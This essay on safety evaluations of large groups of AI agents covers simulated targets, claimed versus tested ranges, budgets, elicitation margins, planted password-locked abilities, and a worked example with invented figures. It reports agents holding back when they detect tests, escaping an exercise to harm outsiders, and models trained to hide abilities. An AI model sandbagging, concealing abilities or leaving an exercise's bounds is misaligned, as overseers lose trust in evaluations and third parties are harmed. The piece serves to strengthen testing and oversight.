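Evaluators can measure how reliable their reader is by planting known examples of sharing, cheating and holding back in some transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it misses a third of them, finding no underperformance in the other transcripts is weak evidence that there was none. Evaluators may also need more time than a developer wants to wait before a release. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

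### Real targets or simulated ones

The most informative trial for a safety case would use a large group of the most capable agents, with long budgets, no safeguards and realistic targets. Each of these features also makes the trial more dangerous. OpenAI's July evaluation had most of them, and some of the harm fell on people outside OpenAI who had never agreed to take part.

The obvious compromise is to simulate the target. A simulated company has no customers to harm, and evaluators can reset it to give every group the same starting point. They know where its weaknesses are, which makes partial progress easier to score, and they can add simulated defenders. For most questions about large groups, I think evaluators should start with a simulation. If a group takes over a realistic simulated network, evaluators have strong evidence against the claim that it can't take over a real one, without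 anyone having to attack a real network.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a simulation contains only what its designers put there. In July, the agents used somebody else's server and passwords that strangers had left exposed on the internet. A simulated company might well leave out such openings, which would handicap thousands of agents more than one, because a large group can search for them more widely. A simulation can also overstate what agents can do, as with the misconfigured router on AISI's harder network. Finally, agents may recognise a simulation and behave differently, for instance by holding back.

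Simulated targets don't contain the agents either. ExploitGym's targets were isolated copies of software, so attacking them as intended would have harmed nobody. The damage came from agents that went outside the exercise. Agents in a simulation don't need access to real systems, but the trial still needs separate runs, caps and a working way to stop it.

The evaluators can then increase the number of agents in steps, for example from 10 to 100 to 1,000, checking the logs for unauthorised contact before each increase. This is slower, and a small trial may not reveal a weakness that only a large group would find. OpenAI's agents needed to find a few traces of each other to get started, and ten agents might not have left any.

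## Deciding which configuration is enough for a safety case

Even a careful trial covers only a few configurations, and an attacker may choose one that nobody tried. A developer can't test every possible group before releasing a model, so it has to specify two ranges in its safety case. The tested range is the set of configurations that the evaluators ran. The claimed range is the set for which the developer says the model can't do the dangerous thing. The claimed range is normally larger, and the developer has to justify the difference.

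A safety case could claim that "up to 1,000 copies of this model, however someone organises them, cannot take over this network within 24 hours". This gives a range in which a critic can look for a counterexample, unlike the claim that "this model cannot take over a company's network".

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a simple model of what testing can miss. They put dangers on a single scale and estimate a model's danger by the highest level that it reaches in any test. In their model this estimate is never too high, but it is often too low. If the true level y lies above a threshold y\*, the chance that the tests reveal this is

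1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y\* to y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u. If r is 1 everywhere, the tests catch a model half a unit above the threshold 39% of the time and one three units above it 95% of the time. Now suppose that only large groups can reach the levels above the threshold, and that the evaluators test no large groups. Then r is zero over that whole stretch, and so is the chance of detection, however many tests they run on single agents.

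### What existing guidance asks for

Published guidance mostly matches elicitation effort to the attacker but doesn't specify how many agents to test. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues takes this approach and has no procedure for testing groups. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to match the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers and the harness and tools that users will probably have. Its passage on elicitation covers the computing a model uses while it runs, but not the number of agents.

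OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains why the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. "With the right tools and access", the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. This description accounts for what a harness adds to the model, but it doesn't specify how many copies work together. OpenAI may still add a number, since it was rewriting the framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

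Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument instead. The thresholds describe the attackers and sometimes their money, but not how many agents they run.

Anthropic does test groups, though apparently for other purposes. Its report on Claude Opus 4.8 lists the multi-agent tests under general capabilities, and no heading in the chapters on chemical, biological and cyber risks refers to groups. The summary of its report on Claude Opus 5 also mentions multi-agent tests among the general capability tests. The company therefore already has harnesses it could use on dangerous tasks.

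With so little guidance, a developer could choose among four standards. It could test the configuration it deploys, test the configurations a particular attacker could afford, test the strongest known design and add a margin, or claim inability only up to some group size and rely on safeguards above it.

### Testing what the developer deploys

The easiest standard to apply is to test the largest group of agents the developer offers customers. For GPT-5.6, that means four agents, the default. The test is inexpensive to run, other evaluators can repeat it, and it matches the setup most people will use. It suits a claim about a customer who asks the product for something harmful without building any software around it.

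Customers can change default settings. OpenAI sets no fixed upper limit on the number of subagents, so the size of the largest deployed group is unclear. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without using the product at all.

The standard becomes much stricter if it includes the developer's own use. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem, so it would have to test groups of 10,000. Anthropic's policy covers some internal use. Its Risk Reports, regular public assessments of its models, must include unreleased models that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Developers will probably be the first to run very large groups, so a sensible minimum is that a developer should not run a larger group than it has tested.

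### Testing what a named attacker could afford

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons contains the most useful description of an attacker. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy such a weapon, with the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19, without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. A footnote gives the example of "a program with millions of dollars available", supported by people with recent doctorates from top universities.

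Until May 2026 the threshold referred only to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Specifying a sum of money is an improvement, because evaluators can work out how many agents it would buy. At illustrative prices of $20 per million tokens written and $2 per million read, an agent in OpenAI's mathematical run would have cost about $624 if it read 14 times as much as it wrote. A discount for repeated text would reduce that to about $296.

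| Spent on tokens | Agents at $624 each | Agents at $296 each |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 480 | 1,000 |
| $1 million | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| $3 million | 4,800 | 10,100 |

With $3 million, the team in the footnote could run a group of agents about as large as OpenAI's. A real weapons programme would spend much of its money on staff and laboratories, but even a tenth of the $3 million would pay for hundreds of agents.

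Published tests with a stated budget are far smaller. In experiments from 2024, METR gave an agent 500,000 tokens per task, which would cost at most $10 at these prices. Epoch AI's limit is $300 per problem. Anthropic's C compiler cost about $20,000, but it was a demonstration rather than a test of a dangerous capability. OpenAI's July evaluation may have cost far more, but OpenAI meant to test each agent alone. Developers may have run larger group trials without publishing them. Their published results don't show how far a group with a budget of millions could get towards a weapon.

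Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments that a model stayed below the threshold would still work. If those arguments relied on tests of single agents, the footnote weakens them, because a team with millions of dollars would use more than one.

A model crosses another of Anthropic's thresholds if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, five times that would keep about 80 agents running all year at the higher of the two rates above. Testing one agent doesn't show whether 80 agents together can do one researcher's job.

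Testing to this standard costs far more than the attack itself. With the 59 failed runs needed for a 5% bound, testing against a $3 million attacker would cost $177 million. The standard is practical for attackers with little money, but for rich ones it mostly identifies the configuration that the safety case has to cover. Money also isn't the only limit on an attacker. Someone who has broken into a data centre may have thousands of stolen processors and no budget, and a government may have no meaningful limit.

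### Testing the strongest known design and adding a margin

Evaluators can also build the strongest group they can, measure what it does, and assume that other people will build a somewhat stronger one.

METR proposed this for single agents in 2024, in its example elicitation guidelines. The evaluators give the model the best harness available, improve it on development tasks, run the final test and then classify the failures. If a bug cut off the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds, the failure is spurious, and they repair it or count the run as a success. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult technical idea, they may try to fix that on the development tasks, but a failure in the final test counts as a failure. Some failures are trade-offs, where a change that helps on one task would hurt performance on others. Evaluators can repair these during the test or work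 on them beforehand.

At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to raise the score much and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. The procedure doesn't cover groups of agents.

The distinction between spurious failures and failures that should count would apply fairly well to groups of copies. The locks in Git that slowed Cursor's old system were a spurious failure, because better software removed them. The loss of control in groups of GPT-5.6 Sol was also spurious if the wording of the instructions was to blame. If a group can't tell which of its partial results is correct, that failure should count, because no obvious repair would fix it.

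Nobody has a good way to choose the size of the margin. METR tried to estimate it by testing agents built on GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's further training of the model had raised the success rate by 26 percentage points. METR's better prompts, extra tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step added only 8 more points, which could have been chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent.

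A margin of 8 points would have been far too small for LP85, a puzzle game that Park and colleagues' teams of five won 65% of the time and their single agents never won. LP85 had the most striking gap between teams and single agents of the 25 games, so it overstates what cooperation usually adds. But dangerous tasks also differ from one another, and a safety case fails if a group can do even one of them.

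Anthropic had similar difficulty establishing a safety buffer. An early version of its policy required one for models six times larger in scale than the last ones it had tested. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its methods. It also reported that some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, which is the simplest way to use more than one copy of a model.

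More recent guidance, such as the UK AI Security Institute's protocol and Anthropic's current policy, relies less on a fixed number. Evaluations of groups still need some allowance for error in predicting a large group's performance from smaller ones, and for better designs that nobody has tried yet. It helps to estimate the two separately. Evaluators can use their own data for both, checking earlier forecasts for the first and recording how much each redesign improved the score for the second.

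### Relying on safeguards above a certain size

A developer may decide, with good reason, that it can't show what 10,000 agents are unable to do, and stop claiming that it can. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It therefore began to publish reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, whether or not they had crossed the threshold. In May it added that, where it already has the necessary safeguards, whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing", and it may cover the question in less detail.

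OpenAI announced that Astra's hacking skills had reached the Critical level and that this required stronger safeguards. It made no inability claim for those skills, and a developer in that position has no reason to spend $26 million showing that 10,000 agents fail.

But safeguards, too, are tested only under certain conditions. A filter that stops one agent from planning an attack may let through 1,000 agents that each receive a harmless-looking part of the plan. A limit on sessions per account does little against someone with 500 accounts, and neither measure works if the weights are stolen. Evaluators who switch from arguing that the model can't cause harm to arguing that safeguards will prevent it therefore still have to test groups of agents.

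The developer also has to know how strong its safeguards must be. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams won't become much more dangerous. For novel weapons, the argument has to cover well-resourced attackers, and for automated research it has to cover even teams backed by leading states. If 1,000 agents can do work that one agent can't, a test of one agent may lead the developer to choose safeguards that are too weak.

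A combination of approaches is probably best. The attacker's budget should set the range of configurations that the safety case makes claims about. The strongest known design, with allowances, shows how much of that range the evidence covers. Safeguards have to cover the rest, and the developer should test every configuration it deploys itself. If the evidence covers only single agents, the developer should say so and make no inability claim about groups.

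### Planting abilities that the evaluators know are there

To find out whether a group failed because of the model or because of how the group was organised, evaluators can include tasks they know a functioning group can do.

The idea comes from elicitation tests on single models. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) describes models that researchers had trained to hide an ability until they received a password. Knowing the ability was there, the researchers could check which methods brought it out without the password. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts worked but steering, which means altering the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. When a new, more robust technique hid the ability in a programming task, only further training recovered it, so evaluators who relied on prompts would have missed the ability in that task.

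For groups, evaluators can build the difficulty into the task instead of the model. Suppose answering a question requires reading 600 long records, each of which takes an agent ten minutes, and the time limit is two hours. One agent can read only 12 records. Fifty agents need the full two hours just to read, while 100 finish reading in one hour and have another to combine their notes. With 6,000 records, the same task needs more than 500 agents. A series of such tasks shows at what group size the harness stops working. If 100 agents solve the first version but 1,000 agents fail the second, a failure by the same 1,000 agents on a dangerous task is weak evidence about what the model can do.

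These tasks test whether a group can divide work, which is easy here because the records are already separate. In a harder version, the evaluators could train the model to hide a harmless skill unless it receives a password, then give each of ten agents a tenth of the password. The group can use the skill only if the agents realise that their fragments belong together. For a claim about hacking, the evaluators could scatter parts of a login over ten machines in the simulated network, so that the planted task resembles the dangerous one.

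They should also include a few tasks in which each step depends on the one before and no group could meet the time limit. If a group succeeds, the clock or the scorer is faulty, or an answer has leaked.

Planted tasks go out of date as models improve. A record-reading task that needs 50 agents today may need ten when a faster model arrives, and single agents running newer models now solve the games in which Park and colleagues' teams did well. Before each trial, single agents should attempt every planted task with the time and tokens each would have in the group.

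Planted tasks can expose a bad harness, but even a perfect score on them can't establish that a harness gets the most out of the model. If a group solves all 20 planted tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of such tasks it would miss is still 14%. The evaluators also knew in advance how to divide these tasks, while a real attack may depend on a division that neither they nor the agents have thought of.

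### A claim tested to 100 agents and extended to 1,000

Suppose a developer wants to argue that criminals can't use its model to take over the network of a medium-sized company. All the figures here are invented. The criminals can spend $50,000 on tokens, and an agent costs $100 a day to run, so they can afford 500 agents for one day. The developer claims twice that size, which leaves room for falling prices:

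*With all safeguards removed, up to 1,000 copies of this model cannot take over the test network within 24 hours.*

The test network is a simulation with active defenders, and a takeover requires 40 steps. The evaluators first search for a good design. The winning design solves 19 of 20 planted tasks with 100 agents, so the harness works at that size. In the main trial, they run each of five group sizes ten times. No group takes over the network, but the larger ones get further.

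| Agents | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 30 | 19 |
| 100 | 21 |

They also run 1,000 independent agents, none of which gets past step 15. Altogether, the trial takes 2,440 agent-days and costs $244,000.

The prediction uses the number of steps because there were no takeovers at any group size. A straight line against the logarithm of group size, fitted only to groups of up to ten, predicts 22 steps for 100 agents, close to the actual 21. Fitted to all five sizes, the line predicts 26 steps for 1,000 agents. A power law fits almost as well and predicts 29. If single runs typically differ from the curve by 6%, a run on the higher curve could reach step 33. The safety case has to use 33, the highest of these figures.

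The evaluators then add an allowance for better designs. Their final design got four steps further with 100 agents than their first one. A second team had two weeks to beat the final design and gained one step. Adding another four steps for untried designs brings the estimate to 37 steps, three short of a takeover.

They had fixed the stopping rules before the trial. A single takeover would have ended the trial and refuted the claim. If the prediction plus the allowance had reached 40, the developer would have dropped the claim for groups above 100. The search for designs would end once a fresh team gained less than two steps in two weeks of work.

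Three steps is a thin margin, but the most serious objection is a different one. The curves describe groups that work through the 40 steps in order. A group of 1,000 can also search ten times as many places as a group of 100, and it might find a shortcut, such as a forgotten password that opens the central server. Suppose each agent has the same small chance per day of finding one. No agent did in 2,440 agent-days. By the usual bound for zero successes, the chance that a run with 1,000 agents finds a shortcut could still be as high as

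1 − 0.05^(1,000/2,440) ≈ 71%

To bring this down to 5%, the evaluators would need about 58,400 agent-days without a shortcut, which would cost $5.8 million. Since they built the test network, they could instead search it for shortcuts themselves. That would help with the claim as worded, but the developer cares about real companies, where nobody has a list of the forgotten passwords.

A reviewer should first ask for one run with 1,000 agents. It costs $100,000, less than half of what the developer has already spent. One run provides very little information about a success rate, but it is a good test of the forecast. If the group gets past step 33, the curves are wrong. If it stops at step 27, the forecast looks sound, although the bound on shortcuts falls only to 58%.

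Until then, for groups of up to 100, the developer can report that all ten runs at the largest size failed, ending 19 steps short on average. Counting only those ten runs, the upper bound on the chance of a takeover is 26%, so even here "cannot" would overstate the evidence. For groups between 100 and 1,000, the developer has a forecast and almost no evidence about shortcuts. The criminals can afford 500 agents, which is in this second range, so the developer has to rely on safeguards against them, such as monitoring for many accounts working on the same target. It also has to protect the weights, because a thief could run 500 agents without any monitoring.

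### When to reopen the case

The criminals' $50,000 will pay for 1,000 agents once the price falls to $50 per agent per day. Below that price, the claim no longer covers the criminals. The developer can check the price every month at no cost, and it should begin a new trial before the price reaches $50.

Evaluators should first test a new harness in three runs with 30 agents, which cost only $9,000. If it gets more than four steps further than the old design, it has used up the allowance for untried designs, and they should repeat the trial. They should test harnesses that other people publish as well as the developer's own, because attackers will use whichever is best.

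The whole trial needs to be repeated if the developer trains the model further to work in groups, because both the starting point and the slope of the curve could change, even if the model keeps its name. It also needs to be repeated if a fault in the test network made the task harder than intended. If any outside team achieves a genuine takeover, the claim fails immediately.

Anthropic's policy covers such changes less fully. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In between, it has to publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers concern models, so if someone built a harness that made groups of an existing model far more capable, Anthropic could wait for the next scheduled report. A developer could easily add triggers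 for changes in prices and harnesses.

A developer may also withdraw a claim before it has a new result. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. OpenAI acted on early signs in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes the evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level as preliminary, and by then the company had already paused some of its work. A developer that starts to train a model for group work could likewise suspend its claim about 1,000 agents until the new trial is done.

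### What the evaluators should publish

The argument should be easy to attack. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the case about misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, one of which is that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". A safety case about groups could follow this layout, so that a critic can name the claim that fails. It should include:

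- the claimed range, with the attacker's budget, the largest group and the time limit
- every configuration tested, with the number of runs and successes on each task
- the tokens that each configuration used, including those the agents read
- the results of independent copies and of the planted tasks
- the candidate curves, their forecasts for the size held back, and the allowance for untried designs
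- the runs that evaluators stopped or excluded, with the reasons
- the events that would reopen the case, and a date on which it expires

Budgets deserve particular care. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 first listed a limit of one million tokens for one of its multi-agent tests. Six days later, the company corrected the entry to an unlimited budget. The score did not change, but anyone using the original report to judge what an attacker with a fixed budget could do would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

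Some details should stay private. The instructions given to the best group of hackers would save an attacker weeks of work, and so would a description of how a group nearly succeeded. Anthropic's policy is a reasonable example to follow. The company discloses that it has removed something and aims to explain why briefly, and outside reviewers who examine a report see almost everything.

Readers still have to trust the developer for much of this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". For groups of agents, an outside team could check the central claim for fairly little money. In the example, a run with 30 agents costs $3,000. The developer could give the team the harness, enough credit for 20 such runs and two weeks to beat the published score. If the team beat it by more than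 four steps, the developer would have to reopen the safety case.
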